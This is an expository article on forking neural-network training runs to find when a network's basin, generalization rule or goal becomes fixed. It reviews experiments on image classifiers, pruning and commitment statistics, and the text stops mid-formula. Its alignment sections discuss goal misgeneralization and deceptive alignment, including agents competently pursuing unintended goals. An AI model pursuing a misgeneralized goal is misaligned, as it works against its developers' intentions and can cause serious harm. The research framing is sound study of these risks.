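# Forking Training Runs to Find When a Neural Network's Solution Becomes Fixed

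## Training runs, solutions and the question of when they become fixed

In machine learning, forking a training run means saving a partly trained neural network and continuing to train copies of it separately. Researchers do this to find out how early the outcome of training becomes fixed. If the copies train under different random conditions and still end up alike, the saved network had already determined what they have in common. Any differences between them come from the later training.

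### How a network trains

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple connected units. Its behavior depends on the strengths of the connections, called weights. A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, and a language model can have many billions. The weights start as random numbers, so the output is useless at first. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. In a language model, the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the word that comes next.

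The standard method is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the algorithm draws a small batch of training examples, works out in which direction a small change of the weights would raise the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. In symbols,

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇ℓ(θₜ; Bₜ),

where θₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Bₜ for the batch, ℓ for the average loss on it, ∇ℓ for the gradient (the direction of fastest increase) and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move. Many training programs add refinements, such as a running average of past gradients, so a run usually carries some extra numbers along with its weights. These make up the optimizer state.

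Training has several sources of randomness. The initial weights are drawn at random. Each step then depends on which examples happen to be in the batch, and image training often adds random augmentation, such as cropping or mirroring a picture. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, also count small irregularities in the hardware's arithmetic. The randomness during the steps, mainly from data order and augmentation, is called SGD noise. If an experimenter held all of it constant, training would be deterministic and the starting weights alone would determine the final ones.

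A single number, the random seed, often controls both the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs with different seeds differ from the start. Comparing their final networks can show that chance affected the result, but not when it did.

Researchers need checkpoints to study when a solution becomes fixed. A checkpoint saves a run's weights, optimizer state and position in the learning-rate schedule (a plan for the learning rate, which usually changes during a run) at a given step. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes training runs of the Pythia language models, each with 143,000 steps, about two million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch and 154 public checkpoints. The checkpoints are at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every thousand steps.

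Developers train large language models in stages. In pretraining, they train the network on an enormous and varied body of data to produce a base model. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of AI capabilities and risks. Fine-tuning continues training from the base model's weights on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose. Developers may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalizes undesirable ones.

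Fine-tuning one base model twice is already a kind of fork, since both runs start from the same weights. Forking in the middle of pretraining is harder for outsiders, who seldom have the intermediate checkpoints. Some developers do publish them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, announces the release of all the model's intermediate checkpoints.

### Equal scores, different solutions

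A low loss doesn't determine what a network has learned. McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, study this with English question formation. The network has to turn a statement into a question, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" One rule that works is to move the main verb's auxiliary, here "does", to the front, and another is to move whichever auxiliary comes first in the sentence.

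The two rules produce the same question when a sentence has only one auxiliary. The same is true of some sentences with two. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) includes the example "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait," where the main auxiliary is also the first. The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle." Moving the main auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first one gives the ungrammatical "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

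If the training questions include no sentence of that last kind, they don't favor either rule. A network that follows the main-auxiliary rule and one that follows the first-auxiliary rule both get 100% on familiar sentences, so performance on those sentences can't distinguish them. On the new sentences, as Qin and colleagues point out, the main-auxiliary network gets 100% and the first-auxiliary network gets 0%.

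Machine-learning researchers call it underspecification when the training data don't single out one solution. D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, warn that important aspects of a model's decisions can then depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, connect the problem to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems try to do what people want. They argue that networks with equal training performance can compute their answers in essentially different ways, and that standard tests are therefore not enough to show that a network is safe.

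Underspecified data don't by themselves make the outcome random, because learners have inductive biases, which are whatever tips them toward one generalization over another. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, describes a network that learns to tell blue figures of one shape from red figures of another. The network could sort by color or by shape, and swapping the colors at test time shows which it uses. According to Hubinger, networks use color every time. So the data may allow two rules while the architecture and the optimizer exclude one of them in every run. It takes experiments to find out whether a given choice is open at the start of training, and for how long.

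### What might become fixed

The outcome of a run can mean where the network ends up among all possible weight settings, how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, or, if it is an agent, what goal it has. These may become fixed at different times.

The first sense of "fixed" concerns where the solution lies. Every possible setting of the weights can be pictured as a point on a map, with the loss as the height of the ground. Good networks lie in the low places. Along a straight line between two trained networks, where their weights are mixed in changing proportions, the error may stay low or rise. The error barrier is the largest rise above the average error of the two networks. A loss basin is a region of low loss where straight lines between networks cross no barrier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) use this sense of "fixed" in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*,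 where they ask from what step onward a network will end up in the same basin regardless of SGD noise.

Basins are defined in terms of weights, and two runs can land in different basins yet behave identically. For example, reordering the units in a layer, along with all their connections, produces a network that computes exactly the same function but sits at a different point in weight space, possibly across a barrier from the original. The definition also doesn't guarantee that networks in the same basin behave alike on unusual inputs. Kwok and colleagues say it is unclear to what extent training noise leads to networks that differ meaningfully.

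Out-of-distribution behavior is what a network does on inputs unlike its training data. In the grammar example, it is which auxiliary the network moves in the zebra sentence. To measure it, experimenters need test inputs for which the candidate rules give different outputs, so they must have some idea of those rules beforehand. Accuracy on familiar data can't replace this test, because it can be perfect under either rule.

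A trained agent's goal is the outcome it competently pursues. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent must get past obstacles to reach a coin. In their training levels the coin is always at the far right, so an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads for the right-hand end, as long as the coin stays there. Langosco and colleagues distinguish the intended objective, which is the reward the designers chose, from the behavioral objective, which is the one the agent appears to optimize.

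*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing the corresponding task well. The model doesn't need to represent the goal internally or desire it, but it does need to act competently. If an agent gets stuck against a wall in a new level, that is a failure of capability and reveals little about the agent's goal.

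Goals are worth separating from other out-of-distribution behavior, even though tests of both rely on unfamiliar situations, because an agent can keep its skills but pursue the wrong aim, which is more dangerous than losing its skills. Langosco and colleagues observe that incompetence leads only to accidents, whereas a capable agent with the wrong objective can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad situations.

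Each of these outcomes could have its own commitment point, the earliest step from which copies of the run agree on it. Every outcome has one, if only because nothing can change after the last step. A network might settle into its basin early and still switch between grammar rules for most of the run, or it might be certain from the start to learn the main-auxiliary rule while its final basin was still undecided. The commitment point also depends on the kind of difference introduced between the copies. Copies of a checkpoint might agree despite a new data order but disagree after a larger disturbance. An outcome can also be fixed before it is visible. A half-trained network may fail every zebra sentence even though all its possible continuations would get them right.

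### Why the timing matters

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) explain why this matters for AI alignment in a forum post, *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on the particular course of its training. They describe two extreme worlds and are mostly agnostic about which one is real.

Under high path dependence, small changes in training can significantly change how the final model generalizes. The final model depends heavily on which circuits (parts of the network that perform a particular subtask) form early, because an early circuit can remove the need for an alternative. In the grammar example, a network that first learns the first-auxiliary rule already answers every training question correctly, so there is little pressure to learn the other rule. Early circuits remain until the end of training, so predicting the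 final model requires reasoning about the order in which it learned things.

If training works this way, intermediate models are well worth studying. A developer could look for an agent's goal halfway through training, when the model is still fairly simple, and expect the finished system to have the same goal. A little corrective training early on could have a large and lasting effect. But two laboratories following nearly the same recipe might get models with different goals, so they would have to copy safety-relevant procedures exactly.

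Under low path dependence, runs from similar setups end in essentially the same solution, whatever they learned first. New circuits routinely replace old ones, and a property that looks stable at the midpoint may vanish near the end. Early checks are therefore much less useful, and the effects of early interventions don't last. But one can predict the result from the data and the training method's preference for some solutions over others, without following the run step by step. In Hubinger's talk, this preference is for simple solutions. Hubinger points to grokking, in which a network does poorly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then learns the exact algorithm, apparently regardless of what came before. For the opposite view, Hubinger cites reinforcement learning, where repeated runs of one setup often give very different results. Hubinger slightly favors low path dependence in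 the talk.

Later writers disagree, partly because they considered different stages of training. Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, argues that fine-tuning the largest language models is probably path-dependent, because their pretraining stops far short of convergence (the point at which more training brings little improvement). Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, suggest that language models may follow a similar course of learning in pretraining regardless of their details. Their evidence concerns predictions of words in English text, so models that agree on those predictions could still follow different rules on rarer constructions.

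A single scale from low to high path dependence may be too simple. Hebbar and Hubinger distinguish how well a model's state in mid-training predicts the finished model from how well the result of one run predicts the result of another. They leave open whether more of one kind of predictability means less of the other, and Hubinger allows that a training process could have both. Readers of the post objected that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not. One added that low path dependence is harder to establish, since it requires showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. That seems right, and it is a good reason to ask about one specific outcome at a time.

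Forking tests such an outcome directly. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine an agent that learns the wrong goal in half of all runs, and ask whether one could pause a run early and tell which goal it will learn. An experimenter could save one run at 10% of its length, make ten copies and train each to the end with a fresh data order. If some copies pursue the coin and others the right-hand end of the level, the goal was not yet fixed at 10%. If all ten pursue the same thing, the goal was very probably fixed by then, because ten copies that each had an even chance of either goal would all agree only about once in 500 trials. Repeating this at other steps narrows down the commitment point. The experiment also needs several original runs, or parents. If one parent's copies all seek the coin and another's all seek the right-hand end, some early difference between the parents had a lasting effect, as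 the high path dependence view predicts. If the copies of every parent learn the same goal, the setup probably determined it before training began.

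## How to fork a run and measure what is already decided

Pausing a run at 10% and making ten copies is one instance of a general procedure that goes by several names. Frankle and colleagues call it instability analysis. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, call it parent-child spawning, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, call it a forked-run experiment. It goes like this:

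1. Train a network, the parent, from its random initial weights to step k.
2. Save a checkpoint there and copy it, which gives two or more children in the same state.
3. Train each child to the end, with some chosen difference between them, such as a new data order.
4. Compare the finished children.
5. Repeat for other values of k and plot the difference between the children against k.

Frankle and colleagues write the rest of training as a function A(Wₖ, u). It takes the weights at step k and a random draw u (the data order and augmentation for the remaining steps) and returns the final weights. Two children of one checkpoint are then

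W = A(Wₖ, u) and W′ = A(Wₖ, u′),

and the experiment reports f(W, W′), where f is some measure of difference. If k is 0, the children share only their initial weights, and if k is the last step, they are identical.

### Copying the whole state

That notation mentions only weights, but a child needs more than the weights to continue its parent's run. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, define the state of a run as its weights θ together with a velocity v, which is a running total of past gradients. At each step the optimizer computes

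v ← μv + g + λθ
θ ← θ − ηv,

where g is the gradient on the current batch, η is the learning rate, λ is a small constant that pulls the weights toward zero, and μ is the fraction of the old velocity that survives each step. If μ is 0.9, a common value, the velocity from the moment of the fork keeps about a third of its strength after ten steps and takes 44 steps to fade to 1%. An experimenter who copies the weights but resets v to zero gives every child the same jolt. The children remain comparable with one another, but they are continuing a run that never existed.

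Forking a run may also require saving its position in the data. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model of 1.6 billion parameters whose training anyone can replay exactly. To resume the data stream, they save how many documents they have used from each source, how many passes through each source they have completed, the state of the random number generator, and a leftover piece of text that did not fill a training window. Children need all of this to train on the parent's data in the parent's order. Children with a new data order still need some of it. Image training usually goes through the whole dataset before it repeats any picture, so a child that reshuffles everything in the middle of a pass will train on some pictures twice and others late. Forking at the end of a pass (an epoch) avoids this problem.

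### Choosing what differs between the children

The most common choice is fresh SGD noise. Each child gets its own data order and augmentation from the fork to the end of training, so the children's updates differ slightly at every step. Frankle and colleagues and Fort and colleagues both do this. Ordinary training has the same kind of randomness, so fresh noise is the right choice for testing whether a run could have turned out differently. It can't show whether the children separated because of noise in the first hundred steps after the fork or noise that accumulated later.

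Kwok and colleagues copy the network at step k and add a small vector to one copy's weights, θ′ₖ = θₖ + σε. They then train both copies on the same batches, in the same order, with the same augmentation, so any difference between the trained copies comes from that perturbation. The vector ε gives the perturbation's direction and σ its size, on a scale where σ = 0.01 is about 1% of the size of the initial weights. A "batch" perturbation points along the gradient of one extra batch, so it resembles one additional training step. A "Gaussian" perturbation is random noise with the same spread as the initial weights. The experimenter can make the perturbation much smaller or larger than ordinary SGD noise.

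Another option is to give the child runs different data. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, split a set of images in half and trained one copy of a network on each half. In their cleanest comparisons, they matched the batches so that both copies trained on the same sequence of labels but different images. They copied their networks only at initialization, but the design works at any step. Barez and colleagues mention a related method, in which researchers temporarily degrade the training data. Degrading the data early in training causes permanent deficits that the same degradation later does not cause.

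In reinforcement learning, the children can get different rewards. An experimenter could fork a CoinRun agent and move the coin away from the right-hand end in only one child's levels. If the children still ended up with the same goal, that would be stronger evidence that the goal was already fixed at the fork than if they had differed only in random noise, because the goal would have persisted despite contrary evidence as well as chance.

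An outcome can be fixed under one of these differences but still change under another. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of ResNets, a common kind of image classifier, on two halves of a dataset with different SGD noise. When both halves had the same mix of labels, the copies ended in one basin. When one half had most examples of five classes and the other half most examples of the other five, the copies ended in different basins. Kwok and colleagues found that networks already stable to SGD noise still separate after a large enough push.

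### Measuring how different the children are

For basins, the standard measure is the error barrier. Let E(W) be the error of a network with weights W, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the first child's share in a mixture of the two children's weights. Then

barrier = max over α of E(αW + (1 − α)W′) − ½[E(W) + E(W′)].

Suppose the children have 8% and 9% error and the worst mixture, at the midpoint, has 40%. The children's average error is 8.5%, so the barrier is 31.5 percentage points. Frankle and colleagues try 30 evenly spaced mixtures and call a checkpoint stable to SGD noise if the barrier is below 2 points. The 2-point margin allows for measurement noise and matches the small rises in error that earlier researchers found along curved low-error paths between networks.

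Kwok and colleagues use training loss instead of error, try 11 mixtures, and subtract the height of a straight line between the two children instead of their average. Both ways of subtracting give the same barrier when the children are equally good, as they nearly always are in those experiments, but not when one child is much worse. If the error climbs steadily from 8% at one child to 20% at the other, subtracting the average gives a barrier of 6 points, while subtracting the line gives zero.

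The choice of metric also matters, because an experiment that reports only the loss can miss a drop in accuracy. Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of a network on satellite images taken in different bands of light. The loss barriers between the copies were small, but the precision of the mixtures fell by up to 15%.

The distance between the weights, ‖W − W′‖ = √Σᵢ(wᵢ − w′ᵢ)², is easier to compute. The sum has one term for each weight. Some researchers instead use the angle between the two sets of weights, which ignores their overall size. Neither number has a clear interpretation. Frankle and colleagues found children that were far apart even though they shared a basin, and Hepburn and colleagues found simple networks whose weights were nearly at right angles even though there was no barrier between them.

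To compare behavior, one can count the test examples that the two children label differently. The raw count depends on accuracy, because two children that are each wrong on 10% of the examples can't disagree on more than 20%. Fort and colleagues correct for this. They divide the rate of disagreement by the rate one would expect from two networks of the same accuracy that make their mistakes independently. For error rates p and p′ and K classes, the expected rate is

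Z = p(1 − p′) + p′(1 − p) + pp′(K − 2)/(K − 1).

The first two terms cover examples that only one network gets wrong, and the last covers examples that both get wrong in different ways. With ten classes and 10% error each, Z is about 0.189. If two such children disagree on 6% of the test images, their normalized disagreement is 0.06/0.189, or about 0.32. A value of 0 means they always give the same label, and 1 means their mistakes are unrelated. To measure out-of-distribution behavior, the experimenter would instead count disagreements on inputs like the zebra sentence.

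Two networks can also give the same answers by different internal steps. Kwok and colleagues feed 1,000 inputs to both children and record the activity in the last block of layers. For each child they make a table of how similar this activity is for every pair of inputs, adjusted so that its rows and columns average zero. If A and B are the two tables, the distance between them is

d = arccos(⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)),

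where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖A‖ is √⟨A, A⟩. The name for this is Angular CKA (centered kernel alignment). A distance of 0 means that the same pairs of inputs produce similar activity in both children, and π/2 means that the tables have nothing in common. Reordering the units in a layer doesn't change the tables, so two children can have a distance of 0 and still lie in different basins.

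Fort and colleagues add two finer measures. In many networks, each unit is either on or off for a given input, and the first measure is the share of units that are on in one child and off in the other. The second compares the children's tangent kernels, using a cosine formula like the one above. A tangent kernel records, for each pair of examples, how much a small training step on one would change the output for the other, so it describes how the network would learn next.

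### The probability that an outcome is still open

A rule or a goal is often a yes-or-no matter. Let Y be 1 if the finished network has it and 0 if not. For example, Y could be 1 if the network moves the main auxiliary in most of the zebra sentences. Now define

qₖ = P(Y = 1 | full state at step k).

qₖ is the share of children that would show the behavior if we trained an unlimited number of them with fresh SGD noise. The behavior is fixed when qₖ is 0 or 1. Some useful properties of qₖ follow from standard probability theory and are not results of Frankle, Kwok or the other experimenters.

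To begin with, qₖ has no expected drift. The probability now is the average of the probabilities after one more step, weighted by how likely each possible next state is:

qₖ = E[qₖ₊₁ | state at step k].

If q is 0.6 now and the next thousand steps will take it to either 0.9 or 0.3, the two must be equally likely. The equation holds only for the full state, which must include everything from the run's history that can affect what comes next. It also implies that an outcome that has become certain stays certain. Probabilities can't exceed 1, so their average can equal 1 only if all of them do.

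The variance of Y measures how unpredictable the outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability q, it is q(1 − q), which is at most 0.25. Let p be the probability of the behavior over all runs, which is also the average of qₖ over all parents. Then

E[qₖ(1 − qₖ)] = p − E[qₖ²] and Var(qₖ) = E[qₖ²] − p².

Adding the two gives p − p², which is the variance of Y, so

Var(Y) = E[qₖ(1 − qₖ)] + Var(qₖ).

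E[qₖ(1 − qₖ)] is the open part of the variance, which depends on noise after step k. Var(qₖ) is the settled part, which comes from differences that already exist between the parents. Suppose an agent learns the wrong goal in half of all runs, so the variance of Y is 0.25. Suppose also that at 10% of training, half the parents have q = 0.9 and the other half have q = 0.1. The open part is then 0.09 and the settled part is 0.16, so 64% of the variance is already settled at 10% of training. At k = 0, the settled part is the effect of the random initial weights alone.

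On average, the open part can't grow. Given the state at step k, the mean of qₖ₊₁ is qₖ, and therefore

E[qₖ₊₁(1 − qₖ₊₁) | state at step k] = qₖ(1 − qₖ) − Var(qₖ₊₁ | state at step k).

Since a variance is never negative, the expected remaining variance falls or stays the same at each step. The remaining variance of a single run can still rise, for example from 0.09 to 0.24 if q drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The children of one parent may therefore agree less at a later fork than at an earlier one, but average agreement over many parents should not fall.

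All of this assumes that the children get the same kind of noise the original run would have had and follow its training plan. The conclusions do not extend to perturbing the weights or changing the data. Networks can become more sensitive to those changes as training goes on, and Kwok and colleagues report cases where longer pretraining made a language model less stable during fine-tuning.

### How many children it takes

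Two children are too few to estimate qₖ well. The probability that exactly one of them has the behavior is 2qₖ(1 − qₖ), which is only 18% at qₖ = 0.9. About four pairs in five would therefore agree, even though one run in ten still goes the other way. Two children are enough to reveal a barrier of 30 points, because each pair gives a numerical measurement of the barrier. A yes-or-no outcome gives far less information per pair.

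If all n children turn out the same, the 95% upper confidence bound m on the probability of the other outcome satisfies (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Children, all in agreement | Largest probability of the other outcome (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If ten copies all seek the coin, it is very unlikely that the goal was still 50/50 at the fork, but the result is compatible with one in five continuations learning something else. With twenty copies, that chance could still be about 14%, which is a lot if the other outcome is a dangerous goal.

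The cost rises quickly. A child forked at 5% of training needs 95% of a full run. Twenty children at each of 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of training need

20 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.98 + 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.50) ≈ 122 full runs,

and that is for a single parent. Donaghy and colleagues needed about 28 days of computing on 48 specialized chips for one run of Open-1B, so this experiment would occupy their cluster for more than nine years. Their run was unusually slow because they made every calculation exactly repeatable, which cost about five times as much as ordinary optimized software. Without that requirement the experiment would still take nearly two years.

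An experimenter can reduce compute by forking at a few widely spaced steps first, then adding forks only where the children begin to agree. Another way is to use many parents with two children each. Across parents, half the rate of disagreement within pairs is an unbiased estimate of E[qₖ(1 − qₖ)], the average open variance. This estimate describes the training setup well but gives almost no information about any one parent.

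Avoiding the retraining would save even more compute. Zhang and colleagues estimate how a finished model would have differed without one stage of its training, using only the record of the original run. Their method removes a step and uses a linear approximation to carry the effect forward through all later steps. The approximation is reasonable while the real and hypothetical runs stay close together. It is least trustworthy when a small difference sends them to separate basins, and detecting such cases is the main reason to fork a run.

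### Other explanations for agreement

Children forked late might agree only because they have had less time to separate. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every child for the full length of a run, whatever its fork step, and restarted the learning-rate schedule from the beginning. In the two kinds of image classifier they tested, the barriers were indistinguishable from those in the ordinary procedure, so shorter training did not explain the agreement. Fort and colleagues also train each child for as many epochs as the parent. But restarting the schedule brings back the high learning rate of early training, so the resulting children no longer show how the original run might have ended. Estimating qₖ requires children that keep the original schedule and train only for the remaining steps.

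The schedule matters even without a restart, because the learning rate also controls the strength of the noise. Hepburn and colleagues approximate the scale of the noise in plain SGD as g = η(N/B − 1), where η is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples and B is the batch size. With 50,000 images, batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, g is about 39, and a tenfold cut in the learning rate reduces it to about 3.9. Children forked after the cut may agree because they get a tenth of the noise, even if the network is no more settled. One remedy is to repeat the experiment with a constant learning rate, as Fort and colleagues did for one of their classifiers.

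Hardware can introduce unintended differences between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can affect the result. To three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 is 100, because rounding removes each 0.4, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) is 101. Training chips split long sums into many parts and add them in parallel, and the order can vary between runs. Such tiny differences can have large effects. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single bit in the initial weights leads to a vastly different final model.

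Nondeterministic computation hardly matters when the children get fresh SGD noise, since they differ at every step anyway. In an experiment with a single push to the weights, it could make the children separate, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute this to the push. Kwok and colleagues therefore used deterministic computation and confirmed that two copies with no push end up identical. The children should also run on the same kind of machine with the same software. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) reports that PyTorch, a widely used training program, guarantees its deterministic mode only for one release on one platform. The paper also describes the training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, as deterministic from end to end, so exact control is possible at that scale.

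The children of one parent may also agree because of an accident in that parent's early training, so the experiment needs several parents. Frankle and colleagues use three initializations with three data orders each, which is enough when the barrier is large and consistent. Three parents are very few for a yes-or-no outcome. Even if all three settle on the same goal, the 95% upper bound on the share of other parents that would settle on a different one is 63%.

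## Image classifiers forked with fresh data order

In 2018 two groups of researchers found that curved paths of low error connect image classifiers trained from different random weights, although the straight lines between these networks cross high error barriers. Frankle and colleagues knew of only one exception when they began their experiments. Nagarajan and Kolter had trained small networks from the same initial weights on separate parts of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and error stayed flat along the straight lines between those networks. Frankle and colleagues asked whether larger networks would behave the same way if only the SGD noise differed.

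### Five classifiers

The experiments used five standard networks. LeNet, the smallest, has 266,000 weights and classifies the MNIST digits. ResNet-20 (274,000 weights) and VGG-16 (14.7 million) classify CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten categories. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 classify ImageNet, which has far more photographs and 1,000 categories. Each reported barrier is an average of nine comparisons.

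When training was forked at step 0, only LeNet was stable to SGD noise. The error between its children rose by less than one percentage point. In the other four networks, this error rose to the level of random guessing. For example, two finished ResNet-20 children could each label over 90% of photographs correctly, but a mixture of their weights would do no better than chance.

The barriers shrank as the fork moved later, and all five networks became stable well before the end of training:

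| Network | Images | Stable from | Share of training | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | random guessing | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 | 1.5% | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 | 20% | 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | 33% | 22% |

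These commitment points are based on error on test images. For the three smaller networks, they are the same when based on error on training images. For the two ImageNet networks, the barriers in training error were slightly higher than those in test error at every fork step. ResNet-50 therefore became stable later when measured by training error. Inception-v3, which settles into its basin after 16% of training when measured by test error, did not become stable in training error at any fork step that Frankle and colleagues tried.

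*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (2024) puts the shared training that two networks usually need at about the first 10% of the run. This figure is rough. In the table, ResNet-20 needed about five passes through its training data, while Inception-v3 needed 28. The ImageNet networks differ from the others in data, size and learning-rate schedule, so the comparison can't show which of these delayed them.

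The training recipe also affects stability. Kwok and colleagues cite an earlier finding that networks are more stable to SGD noise with lower learning rates, larger batches or a warm-up (a gradual rise in the learning rate at the start). When Hepburn and colleagues trained copies of ResNets on different halves of MNIST, the barriers likewise fell as they raised the batch size or lowered the learning rate. Deeper ResNets were less stable under the same conditions. A commitment point therefore depends on the data and training recipe as well as the network.

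### How much training was left

Any smooth loss landscape looks like a bowl up close, so constant error along the line between two nearly identical networks would mean little. Frankle and colleagues therefore checked whether their networks had almost finished training when they became stable. ResNet-20 still got a quarter of the test images wrong at step 2,000, and the rest of training removed two thirds of those errors. When they became stable, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were also closer to their random initial weights than to their final ones.

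The children also ended far apart. As a fraction of the distance a network covers in a whole run, the distance between two finished children was more than half for ResNet-20 and VGG-16, about half for Inception-v3 and a quarter for ResNet-50. All the mixtures along the lines between them were about as accurate as the children. The result is less striking for Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, the two ImageNet networks, because they were already closer to their final weights than to their initial ones when they became stable.

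The control experiment gave every child of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 a full run, so lack of time to separate does not explain their flat lines. That explanation was already unlikely, since a child forked at 3% of the run still has 97% left. Frankle and colleagues report no such control for the ImageNet networks, whose children had at least 80% of the run left.

They also compared siblings throughout training in ResNet-20 and VGG-16, mixing the two siblings' weights at each epoch and measuring the error of the mixture. Siblings that ended in the same basin had generally shared one at every epoch since the fork. For the others, a barrier appeared soon after the fork and grew as the siblings became more accurate. This growth is partly due to the way the barrier is measured, because a mixture's error can't rise much above that of random guessing, which leaves room for a larger barrier when the siblings'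 own errors are lower.

### Sparse subnetworks

Frankle and colleagues developed the fork experiment partly to solve a puzzle about pruning, the removal of weights from a network. Engineers can often remove 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy, but a network that starts out this sparse usually trains badly. In 2019, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which is that a randomly initialized network nevertheless contains a sparse subnetwork that could match the full network's accuracy when trained alone.

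Their method for finding such subnetworks, iterative magnitude pruning, works backward from a finished network:

1. Train the full network to step k, save its weights, and continue to the end.
2. Remove the 20% of weights that are closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their values at step k.
4. Train this subnetwork to the end and repeat from the second step until few enough weights are left.

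For the ImageNet networks, Frankle and colleagues saved computation by removing all the unwanted weights in one round.

With k = 0, the method worked on LeNet. A subnetwork with 3.5% of the weights reached 98.2% accuracy, compared with 98.3% for the full network. The method failed on the standard ResNet-20, where a subnetwork with 16.8% of the weights reached only 88.5%, compared with 91.7% for the full network. Removing the same number of weights at random did just as well. But the method succeeded on ResNet-20 trained with a lower learning rate or a warm-up, and nobody had a good explanation for the difference.

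Frankle and colleagues found one by forking the subnetworks. At these extreme levels of sparsity, the subnetworks that matched the full network's accuracy were the same ones that were stable to SGD noise. ResNet-20's subnetworks became stable when their weights were reset to a slightly later step, k = 500, which is less than 1% of the way through training, and they reached full accuracy from about the same step. Subnetworks of ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 became stable and reached full accuracy when reset to epochs 5 and 6, respectively. In ResNet-20 and VGG-16, only the stable subnetworks reached zero error on the training images.

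A barrier between two children predicted that each child would be less accurate than the full network, so the barrier is related to accuracy as well as to the shape of the loss landscape. The experiment doesn't show that instability causes the lower accuracy, because a subnetwork that is hard to train might have both problems.

The connection was also limited to networks with between 13% and 51% of their weights remaining, where stability and full accuracy appeared at about the same step. An unpruned ResNet-20 is unstable at step 0 but still trains to full accuracy, so instability does not visibly harm a network with plenty of weights. Even random subnetworks reach full accuracy when more than 80% of ResNet-20's weights remain.

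*Model Merging* (2026), a survey of ways to combine trained networks, incorrectly says that pruning preserves full accuracy only if the full network is stable to SGD noise. ResNet-50's subnetworks were stable and fully accurate from epoch 5, but the full network did not become stable until epoch 18.

One pruned version of VGG-16 showed an unusual pattern with k = 1,000, where a barrier rose between the siblings soon after the fork and then shrank to zero by the end of training. Siblings that separate early can therefore end up in the same basin, so a barrier measured halfway through a run doesn't establish that they will finish in different ones.

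### Learning before and after the basin is settled

Fort and colleagues studied what else happens in a network around the time its basin becomes fixed. They forked ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. They repeated the experiments with a wider ResNet, a plain six-layer network and a ResNet-20 without batch normalization (a step that rescales the signals inside the network). Most runs lasted 160 or 200 epochs.

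Their main estimate is that the barrier between children disappears when the run is forked after two to three epochs. Elsewhere in the paper they give figures from about one epoch to about ten, or between 1% and 10% of training. This roughly agrees with the five epochs that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20.

Fort and colleagues also tracked the tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one image would change the network's outputs for other images. In the theory of extremely wide networks with tiny learning rates, the kernel keeps its random initial form throughout training, and the network fits the data using only the features it started with.

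The kernel of a real network changed a great deal. Fort and colleagues compared the parent's kernel at moments 0.4 epochs apart and found that it changed fastest in the first few epochs, slowed down as the barrier between children disappeared, and then kept changing at a low, steady rate. The curves for the kernel's rate of change and the barrier match closely, but many quantities change quickly at the start of training, so the match doesn't show that the changing kernel causes the instability.

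To find out how useful the kernel was at each stage, they trained a network normally up to epoch t and then replaced it with a linear approximation,

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; wₜ) + Jₜ(x)(w − wₜ).

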